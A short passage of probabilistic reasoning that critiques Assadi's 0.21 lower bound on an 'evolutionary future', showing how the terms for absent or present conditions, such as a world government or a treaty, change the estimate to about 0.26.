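Let q be the probability of an evolutionary future if all three conditions are absent, and r the probability if at least one is present. With the same illustrative values, the total is

P(evolutionary future) = 0.21q + 0.79r

Assadi's lower bound of 0.21 sets q to 1 and leaves out the second term. If q is a half, the first term falls to about 0.1, so 0.21 is no longer a safe lower bound. The second term covers the chance that a world government never uses its power to restrain competition, or that a treaty restrains the wrong things. If r is a fifth, this term adds about 0.16, which brings the total to about 0.26.
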